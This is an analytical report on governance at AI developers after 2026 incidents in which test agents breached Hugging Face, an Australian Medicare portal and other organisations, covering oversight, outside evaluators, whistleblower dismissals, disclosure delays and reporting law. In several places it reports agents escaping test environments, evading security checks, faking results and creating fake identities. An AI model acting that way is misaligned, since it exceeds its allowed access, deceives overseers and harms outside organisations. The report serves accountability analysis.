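The reporting arrangement is probably the most useful part of the accord for directors, because a board committee that hears from an internal team and an outside auditor can compare their reports with management's account. But neither Business Standard's summary nor National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes a right for the committee to halt training or block a launch. OpenAI's board could already delay releases, so the accord mainly gives it more information.

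It is also voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review points out that it sets no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, and does not specify who the auditors will be or what they must test.

Some deadlines followed on December 3, after officials met the companies. According to a White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, so an auditor could start work a month before those standards exist. The board promise is weaker, since the companies "will aim" to have the committee meet by the end of January to review compliance.

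The wording also leaves the company to hire its own auditor. At companies listed in the United States, the board's audit committee must by law appoint, pay and oversee the financial auditor, so that managers do not choose the person who checks their accounts. AI developers could apply the same rule to safety auditors without waiting for legislation.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi notes that OpenAI presented its first outside assessors as a way of meeting its commitments under the accord. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to assess, among other things, whether models have tried to undermine OpenAI's control during internal use. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

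Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

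Their access may be enough to judge how a model behaves, but it is much less suited to finding out why staff let work continue after a warning. Directors who want to know that will have to ask for the records themselves.

### How would anyone know that a redesign changed decisions?

Changing who reports to whom may not change any decisions. Most of the evidence needed to judge OpenAI's changes is not public.

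| Evidence | What outsiders know about OpenAI | What would be more convincing |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped launches | The company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | A launch that senior executives wanted and safety staff or directors prevented |
| Budgets | It promised the Superalignment team 20% of its computing power in 2023 | Safety's share of staff and computing before and after July 2026 |
| Reporting lines | Safety teams report to Glaese, and leaders for each major risk report to Jain | Who can dismiss the head of safety, and whether that person can go directly to the board |
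| Veto rights | The board can delay a release, and management can act without the Safety Advisory Group | A rule that work cannot proceed until a named person outside research agrees |

GPT-6.1 Astra is the best available case of a stopped launch. Jain told CBS News, in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, that there was a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and keeping it from giving up on difficult tasks. The new model had improved on persistence. Safety staff who work close to research should be good at weighing the two, and the decision counts against the claim that the merger left nobody willing to hold back a product. But Altman and the product teams may also have wanted to hold the model back.

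Budgets can show whether a developer kept a promise when other projects competed for the same resources. Obsolete cites a report by Fortune that the Superalignment team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it. Budget figures for 2026 could mislead, because moving safety staff into research could shrink a separate safety budget without reducing safety work. The hours spent on safety tests and the computing used for them would be a better measure than any department's budget.

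Anthropic's policy goes further on paper than OpenAI's on veto rights, because its Responsible Scaling Officer makes the main decisions jointly with the chief executive and could presumably refuse to agree. This power would have little effect if the chief executive could easily replace an officer who refused.

A record of disagreements would be more informative than any of these rules. Each year OpenAI could publish how often the Safety Advisory Group advised against a launch or training run, how often management went ahead anyway, and how often the SSC asked for a delay, all without revealing anything about unreleased models. A count of zero would be hard to interpret, because researchers might have dropped their riskiest plans before review, or safety staff might have stopped objecting, so OpenAI would also need to report how many plans changed during review.

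## Can staff still speak freely after an incident?

After an incident, a developer has good reason to ask for more reports, even of small oddities that people used to ignore, because safety staff can only act on problems they are told about. It also has new reasons to restrict what employees know and whom they talk to. OpenAI faced this conflict in autumn 2026, when it dismissed three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information and they accused it of punishing them for their safety work.

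### More reporting and more secrecy

The events before the Hugging Face intrusion are a strong reason for wider reporting. In May and June, two groups of employees knew about the agents' message board, but the leaders who handled the July 5 outage did not. Automated alerts help with known kinds of misbehaviour, but employees can also notice things that nobody thought to look for.

Developers have legitimate reasons for secrecy after an incident. A description of how agents escaped could help an attacker if the flaw hasn't been fixed. Engineers' guesses about the cause could become evidence in a lawsuit, so lawyers often want staff to put less in writing. Competitors and spies would also like to know how a model works. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, OpenAI dismissed the researchers weeks after the arrest of a Saudi national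 accused of bugging its meeting rooms.

Details of a model's design can be both a trade secret and a safety warning. On September 1, the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation carried in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Competitors would value such a design, but it would also weaken chain-of-thought monitoring. Outside researchers cannot judge how serious that is without knowing something about the design.

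### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang worked on AI safety. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood review of the intrusion. Balesni had been urging developers to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. Wang had signed a letter that summer calling for slower AI development.

OpenAI started a leak investigation after The Information's article. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside reviewers, as the suspected leaker. They asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI dismissed all three about a week later, on October 1. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and the three deny sharing any outside the company.

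Their descriptions of the reasons they heard appear in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and in the Journal's investigation:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He removed company secrets from his proposal and had permission to discuss it with Greenblatt |
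| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, and she reported opening a sensitive message by mistake |

Korbak adds that OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing.

In an October 9 statement printed by Financial Express, OpenAI said the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the breach of trust was significant and went beyond what they had disclosed, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR that they had broken policies more than once, and not only in dealing with an outside evaluation group. It told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason it acted against them. It also said that Wang's access to the inbox was not itself the problem.

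The three had published an open letter the day before to OpenAI's board and several safety bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety assessors and to make sure people can still monitor its most advanced models. They also wanted its safety researchers to remain free to talk openly with outside ones. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they feared the company would use their dismissal as a pretext to end its outside partnerships. OpenAI's research leaders said they agreed with the recommendations, so the dispute is mainly about what the three did and why they lost their jobs.

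OpenAI has not published what information it believes the three researchers mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also notes that the company gave no more specific reason. Employers often keep such matters private, which can also protect former employees. However, Balesni has invited OpenAI to write to the three directly with any specific concerns, which it could do without publishing anything.

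The surrounding evidence does not settle the question. The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of 'chilling' safety efforts* cites an open letter saying that nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed a petition in July for an industry-wide slowdown. Open disagreement was therefore common, which fits OpenAI's description of its culture. But signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is safer than working closely with an outside critic. OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it reportedly dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

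### What if executives had already heard the warning?

On October 29, twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They also sent 11 sets of questions, including what the three researchers had shared and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The answers were due by November 13, but OpenAI does not appear to have published them.

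The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the intrusion, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, a better reporting channel would not have solved the problem, because people with the power to act had already received the warning. Employees who see that happen may stop reporting because they think it is useless.

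California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 and blamed the intrusion on a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. The claims reported in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* concern unsafe testing, not the dismissals, but the lawsuit could still reveal internal warnings. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

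### Why colleagues may go quiet

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in *Organizational Silence* (2000) that employees withhold concerns when they believe speaking up is futile or dangerous. Employees form this belief together, by comparing experiences and interpreting what happens to others. Someone who has never had trouble with a manager can therefore learn to keep quiet after a colleague is dismissed. Morrison and Milliken expected silence to be more likely in organisations where decisions are centralised and staff have no formal way to send criticism upward.

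In a 2003 study, Patricia Hewlin and her co-authors interviewed 40 employees, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The sample is too small and particular to estimate how common this is at AI developers, but it suggests that staying silent is ordinary behaviour, even without a scandal.

A justified dismissal can have this effect because colleagues see the dismissal but not the evidence. Suppose an employee initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the company punishes people for talking to outside safety groups. If it does, she would expect a dismissal like this one with a probability of 60%. If it doesn't, genuine misconduct could still lead to one, with a probability of 10%. After the dismissal, her suspicion should rise to

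(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 40%.

She still thinks the dismissal was probably justified, but her suspicion of retaliation is four times as strong. If the company then showed her evidence ten times as likely to exist after real misconduct as after retaliation, her suspicion would fall to about 6%, lower than it was at the start. A company that keeps its evidence private loses this chance to reduce suspicion.

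The least certain reports will probably disappear first. An employee who is convinced that a disaster is coming may risk her job to report it, but someone who has noticed AI agents leaving each other notes in a package store has much less reason to, since the notes may turn out to be harmless.

But enforcing confidentiality could also help information move inside the company, provided that employees know what the rules forbid. If leaks go unpunished, executives may invite fewer people to meetings and keep new designs from the safety staff who ought to examine them.

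It is unclear how much OpenAI's employees have changed their behaviour. Korbak told the Journal that his former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties and raise safety concerns. He may be right, but he is a party to the dispute, and an anonymous staff survey would be much better evidence.

Amy Edmondson studied the same problem in teams. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), she defined psychological safety as a team's shared belief that it is safe to take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or asking for help. She surveyed 51 teams at a manufacturing company and asked the managers and others who received each team's work to rate it. Teams with more psychological safety sought feedback and discussed errors more, and teams that did this more performed better. The surveys cannot establish whether safety or good performance came first, because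 success may also make people feel safe.

### When more reports are good news

Edmondson's 1996 study of medication errors gives a reason not to judge safety by the number of reports. She compared eight nursing teams in two hospitals. Investigators looked for errors by reviewing patients' charts and asking staff, and staff rated their nurse manager and the way their team worked in a separate survey. Better-led teams had higher rates of detected errors, although Edmondson had expected them to have fewer errors.

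A research assistant who did not know these results then observed the teams and interviewed their members. In some teams, nurses discussed mistakes openly, while in others they feared blame and hid them. The more open teams generally had more detected errors. Edmondson concluded that good leadership had probably made people more willing to reveal errors, rather than more likely to make them. This interpretation is persuasive but not proven, because the study covered only eight teams and could not observe the true number of errors.

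An invented example shows how badly a board could misread its own figures:

| Year | Actual problems | Share that staff report | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reform | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| After a successful reform | 80 | 60% | 48 |
| After staff become afraid | 100 | 15% | 15 |

Directors who looked only at the last column would think that the successful reform had made the company less safe and that fear had made it safer. It would be better to have someone search a random sample of agent logs for problems, then check how many of them staff had already reported. If reviewers found 20 problems and staff had reported 12 of them, the reporting rate would be about 60%.

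### What California's SB 53 protects

In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers also complained about confidentiality terms to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

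SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, has protected some of these disclosures since January 1, 2026. A developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for reporting a violation of the law's safety requirements or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report is true, but it can turn out to be wrong. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and other covered employees with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

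Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give anyone who makes a report monthly updates, and share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report does not receive that report.

In court, an employee must show that a protected report contributed to the employer's retaliation. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. This standard favours employees, and a lawsuit could force a company to produce evidence it would otherwise keep private.

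The gaps are large:

- Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents count as covered. An ordinary engineer who happens to see something alarming may not qualify, and contractors don't. Late amendments had narrowed eligibility, as Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports.
- A catastrophic risk means one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee who saw the agents' message board in May might have struggled to argue that it met this standard.
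- The law does not protect disclosures to journalists or to private groups such as METR.
- Anonymity is weak when only four or five people know the fact in a report.
- Quarterly sharing is slow. A report in late May could have reached OpenAI's directors as late as August, after the intrusion.

Other laws fill some of these gaps. California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the authorities or to a superior, but many dangerous decisions about AI are legal. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of its AI Act since August 2, 2026. The directive also covers contractors and, under strict conditions, people who go public.

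The three researchers probably counted as covered employees, given their jobs. That status would not protect what they told METR or Greenblatt. It might protect concerns they raised with executives, if they had reasonable cause to believe there was a substantial danger and not just a worrying trend in model design.

### Can employees talk to outside assessors?

OpenAI's agreements of November 16 partly met the first request in the open letter. METR was one of the four organisations, so the company had not cut it off as Balesni had feared. The agreements did much less to meet the third request, for open dialogue. According to Boise State Public Radio, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This may work for a scheduled technical interview, but an employee who fears the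 company is unlikely to contact the assessors on those terms.

Apollo has some protection against OpenAI suppressing what employees tell it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a finding from a conversation with an employee, Apollo can publicly disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions, as thezvi notes. An independent channel that hid the reporter's identity, like the one American pilots can use to report safety problems to NASA, would offer more protection.

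Anthropic announced a different arrangement with METR in October. It told employees they should share information with METR's staff, except for listed categories such as model architectures, which it considers especially likely to leak. A rule like this makes ordinary conversations safer, because employees know in advance what to leave out. But Balesni was worried about architecture, so an Anthropic employee with the same concern would have to raise it inside the company or with the authorities.

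## What do developers tell outsiders, and how soon?

OpenAI took nine days to tell Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems. An Australian government agency waited almost twelve weeks to hear about a smaller break-in. Part of each delay came before OpenAI knew what its agents had done, and the rest came while the company investigated and decided whom to tell. Better monitoring would shorten only the first part of such delays.

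### How long outsiders waited

| Case (2026) | Agents gained access | Developer found out | Affected party heard from developer | Public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 11 | July 20 | July 20 | July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI |
| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24 from Australia's prime minister |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Between July 23 and July 30 | Not given in Anthropic's August update | July 30 |

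OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but Hugging Face already knew about the intrusion and held evidence that pointed to OpenAI, so OpenAI could not have kept the matter secret for long. The Medicare case better shows what a developer does when nobody else has noticed. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

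In another case, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year only after Reuters reported it, as Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune on September 7. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the hijacking for weeks.

Anthropic went public within a week of starting its search, but gave less detail than OpenAI. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion was 37 pages long, according to Fortune (2026). In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive on September 2, US congressman Casar (2026) complained that the company had withheld its logs and not fully answered most of his questions. He still wanted to know whether these three breaches were the only ones, and when Anthropic's rules require staff to tell its leaders, the affected parties or the government about an incident.

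First accounts can also understate how much happened. OpenAI's July 28 update described four outside accounts that its agents had used during the Hugging Face intrusion and "a few" more in other evaluations. By the October hearing, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. These figures count different things, and OpenAI was still searching its records in July, so the difference does not show that it hid anything. But the July update gave readers little idea how many organisations might be involved.

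### The Medicare portal

The breach began when OpenAI asked an internal agent, which ran without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research spending on medicine. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal with statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file.

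OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

Documents that the government later released to parliament show what happened next. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the sequence in Australian time:

- **By August 12:** OpenAI's security team recorded the breach, which it had found by reviewing billions of past agent runs.
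- **September 10:** The team emailed an inbox where Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, receives security tips from the public.
- **September 11:** Agency staff saw the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **September 15:** They confirmed the flaw, informed Australia's cyber intelligence agency and took the portal offline.
- **September 19:** The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach.

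OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it, a total of 83 days using Australian dates. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives 84 days because it uses the American date for the breach.

The portal stayed online for 34 days after August 12 with a flaw that anyone else could have found. OpenAI was responsible for 29 of those days and the Australian government for five. Better handling of the agency's inbox would therefore have helped, but much less than an email from OpenAI in mid-August would have.

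On September 16, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six incident reports, none of which covered the Medicare breach. According to an email from a ministerial staff member, OpenAI had promised to publish incidents that were ready for disclosure within six business days, and those needing minor investigation within 12. The deadline seems least definite for cases that affect a third party, which go on a "Slow Track" where OpenAI aims to publish an initial notice "as soon as possible".

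### Is there a good reason to wait?

OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. A hasty warning can be wrong and might lead an organisation to shut down a useful service. Publishing details of a flaw before anyone has fixed it can also help attackers. Services Australia shared this concern, and one of its security executives planned to ask OpenAI not to announce anything without mutual agreement.

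These are good reasons to delay a public announcement, but much weaker reasons to keep the information from the organisation with the flaw. That organisation has to fix the flaw, and it can often check its own logs faster than the developer can reconstruct what an agent did. Services Australia confirmed the flaw within four days of reading the email, a period that included a weekend.

At the hearing, Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), the company now notifies affected parties immediately and sends them regular updates. It is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. The time OpenAI takes to notify each newly identified organisation would be a better test of this promise than the number of organisations it notifies.

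Hugging Face's announcement shows that even a public notice can be useful before the investigation is complete. By then, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. The notice prompted OpenAI to get in touch. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, explains that OpenAI made the connection when it later asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

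A security team that receives many vague early warnings may start to ignore them, and the public inbox at Services Australia already attracted hoaxes. A developer can reduce this risk by contacting a named security officer or the national cyber agency, and by separating what it has confirmed from what it suspects. It also has to correct its first account as it learns more, because an uncorrected partial account can mislead people, as happened after a 2023 crash involving the robotaxi company Cruise.

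### One company's disclosure became another's alarm

Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation records on July 23, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the investigation. Staff went through 141,006 runs and found three breaches, the earliest from April. Until then, Anthropic had generally used automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished.

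Casar wrote that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the breaches. "Ever" may be too strong, since a victim might have complained or a later audit might have found them. But the breaches had gone undetected for about three months, and OpenAI's announcement led to their discovery within days.

The two companies had different technical faults. OpenAI's agents escaped a closed environment by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a package store, whereas Anthropic's models used an internet connection that somebody had left open by mistake. If OpenAI had told only the software's maker about the flaws, Anthropic would have had no reason to look for its own problem. OpenAI's wider disclosure helped because it showed that models under test could attack real organisations without the developer noticing.

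Early disclosures and detailed ones are useful in different ways. OpenAI's first post contained only preliminary findings, and Fortune reported that critics such as Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, were soon asking for far more. But the post gave Anthropic enough information to start a search. The later technical details helped Anthropic build simulations based partly on the Hugging Face intrusion, which it used to test its own models.

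A simple calculation suggests how much sharing could reduce developers' exposure to a common weakness. Suppose three developers have the same hidden weakness and search for it independently, each with a constant monthly chance of finding it and an average wait of six months. Without sharing, their combined exposure averages 3 × 6 = 18 months. The first discovery comes after 6 ÷ 3 = 2 months on average, so if that company warns the others and all three fix the weakness immediately, the combined average falls to 3 × 2 = 6 months.

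The real benefit would be smaller if the other companies searched slowly or used the same inadequate monitoring. But the calculation leaves out people outside these companies, who may gain the most from an earlier fix.

The first company to disclose incidents takes on most of the risk. California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites more than 80 occasions on which the company told the state that it had lost control of agents during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. That figure counts OpenAI's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks. Lawyers at another developer might conclude that it is safer not to look too hard for such incidents. Developers could reduce this risk by sharing reports confidentially with each other, but that would be a poor substitute for telling victims.

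### A testing contractor in common

Some developers also share a contractor. The Israeli start-up Irregular was the outside testing firm in incidents involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. The OpenAI incident was presumably not the Hugging Face intrusion, because according to OpenAI's technical report, the tests involved in that intrusion ran in OpenAI's own research environment.

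A contractor shared by several companies can repeat one mistake at each of them, but it may also be able to recognise a pattern before any of its clients can. If Irregular had found an open internet connection in one client's tests, it could have checked the other clients' tests that day. Someone would have had to be watching the network traffic, and Irregular's contracts would have had to allow it to warn every client. Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual traffic before July 23, and who was responsible for reviewing the logs. He had received no answer by September 2.

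Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to check the test environment before every evaluation. It also asks them to monitor each run continuously, and to alert a person and end the exercise if the model goes beyond its permitted scope. The published rules set no deadline for the tester to report this to Anthropic, the victim or other developers. Adding one would be an easy improvement, and the tester could warn other clients about a fault in its own systems without revealing anything about Anthropic's model.

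### Who controls what an outside reviewer can report?

An outside reviewer can give the public information that a developer would not have volunteered. How much the public learns depends on who chooses the questions, what the reviewer can see and who decides what to publish. METR and Redwood reached their own conclusions in their review of the Hugging Face intrusion, but they did not choose its subject independently, because OpenAI commissioned the review and agreed its scope.

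A government evaluator has more freedom to disclose what it finds. In early August, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions during its tests. Cai reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* that one agent created fake online identities to get into secure systems. Because the institute ran the tests itself, it did not need a developer to tell it what had happened. But it still needs developers to provide their models, and it cannot report on a model it never receives. ITPro later reported that Anthropic had apparently withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model.

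In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to go further and embed outside evaluators in their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment on September 12. Sam Altman followed with a promise of "employee-like access" at OpenAI. By mid-November, both companies had signed up evaluators:

| Evaluator | Developer | Work | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessments, with employee-like access | METR publishes the results |
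| Accenture | Anthropic | Tests of models, their alignment and their safeguards | No settled standard when announced |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Public reporting, with limits on using staff conversations |
| METR | OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in the largest RL run | Public reporting |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Public reporting |
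| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' behaviour during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

METR's access at Anthropic had started by October 15, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Because Hugging Face has been the target of an AI attack, it may ask questions that a specialist in model testing would not.

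OpenAI signed its four agreements a month later. Assessors can see some of what its researchers see, including unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Boise State Public Radio quotes Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, describing "deep access" to the tools and models that matter most for judging safety claims. But each assessor has a defined project, and access to that project's materials shows them much less of the company than an employee sees. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge, though it may satisfy the White House accord.

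In September, OpenAI set out what it wanted from assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists time to fix problems before publication among the principles, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a responsible disclosure period. Delaying publication in this way is normal practice in software security and protects people while a flaw is open. But the assessor needs the right to publish after a fixed period, even if the developer hasn't fixed the problem, so that the delay can't be used to withhold bad news indefinitely.

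Funding also affects evaluators' independence. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for it. Anthropic has said that funding should eventually come from governments or a shared pool. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter in September calling for evaluators that AI companies do not own or govern, that have no other significant business with those companies, and whose pay does not depend on their findings. Accenture helps businesses deploy AI, so it could struggle to meet the condition on other significant business if much of that work involves Anthropic's models.

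METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Any organisation with enough expertise to assess these models will probably have such ties, since the field is small. Disclosing the ties and using several evaluators seems more realistic than looking for an evaluator with none.

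As described, none of OpenAI's four projects checks whether the company warns victims promptly. Apollo might come across an unreported incident anyway, because it can see flagged behaviour and records of how staff intervened. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators are supposed to be able to report incidents, but no standards yet exist for how they should report their findings. A simple rule would be to give evaluators the list of incidents each month, with the date each victim was told.

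### Would the law have required a report?

The main reporting laws for frontier AI set short deadlines but cover a narrow set of incidents. OpenAI would have easily met the deadline in the Hugging Face case, since it disclosed the incident publicly one day after making the connection. A deadline could have made a difference in the Medicare case, but that case fits the laws' reporting criteria poorly.

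| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Does it cover an unreleased research model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, certain deaths or injuries, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Yes, if the model is large enough |
| New York, RAISE Act | Broadly similar to California | 72 hours | Probably, once the law takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
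| European Union, AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | Probably not, if the model never reaches the market |

California's law defines a frontier model by the amount of computing used to train it (more than 10²⁶ operations), so an internal research model can count even if customers can't use it. It is less clear whether the Hugging Face intrusion counts under the law, because nobody died and the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe.

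The remaining possibility is deception, since the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies and some of them faked results. The law excludes deception in an evaluation designed to produce it, but OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking, so the exclusion might not apply. A regulator would also have to show that the behaviour revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That seems arguable for the roughly 700 agents that attacked another company together. It is much harder to argue for the one agent that got around the blocks on a statistics website, and that agent's target was Services Australia, not OpenAI.

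In Europe, the duty to report begins when a developer places a model on the market. The Next Web points out that the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion had not been placed on the market. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had already released it. OpenAI could argue that the version under test had weaker safeguards than the public one, but the underlying model was the same. The European duty would probably not have applied to the Medicare agent, which ran on an unreleased model. A voluntary EU code of practice adds deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

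If these laws had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI, which took 29 days, would have missed California's deadline by two weeks and New York's by almost four. But the deadlines generally run from when the company discovers an incident, so they would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI discovered the breach, or the three months in which Anthropic did not notice its first one. A strict deadline could also give a company a reason not to search its old records. Lawmakers could address this by also requiring developers to keep logs of agents' actions and review them regularly.

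The reports also go to public authorities, not to victims. A developer could meet every deadline and still leave the owner of a vulnerable server uninformed, unless another law required a warning or the authority passed the information on.

California Attorney General Bonta has so far relied on older, more general law. His November suit accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, partly through misleading statements about the safety of its testing, and of creating a public nuisance. He is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, court orders, and the return of any improper profits. No court has ruled on the claims. Bonta had been preparing for such cases since at least late 2025, when he announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Such investigators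 could check a developer's logs instead of depending on what it chooses to report.

Australia is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome this. To cover a repeat of the Medicare breach, the rules would have to apply to any unauthorised access by a developer's agent, no matter whether the model was on sale or how small the damage was.

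## How far do structures built before the incident decide the response?

At the end of August 2026, news reports described Anthropic's reassignment of about 150 engineers to security work as one of its responses to the break-ins by its models. The engineers had started moving in April, about three months before Anthropic knew of any break-in. Work that began before an incident can determine how a company is able to respond, even though it isn't a lesson from that incident.

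Nolan dated the move to April. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* described it in the present tense, alongside the pauses of that summer. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* gave the number of engineers but no date.

| Date (2026) | Event at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| January | A model under test breaks into other organisations' systems, and nobody notices |
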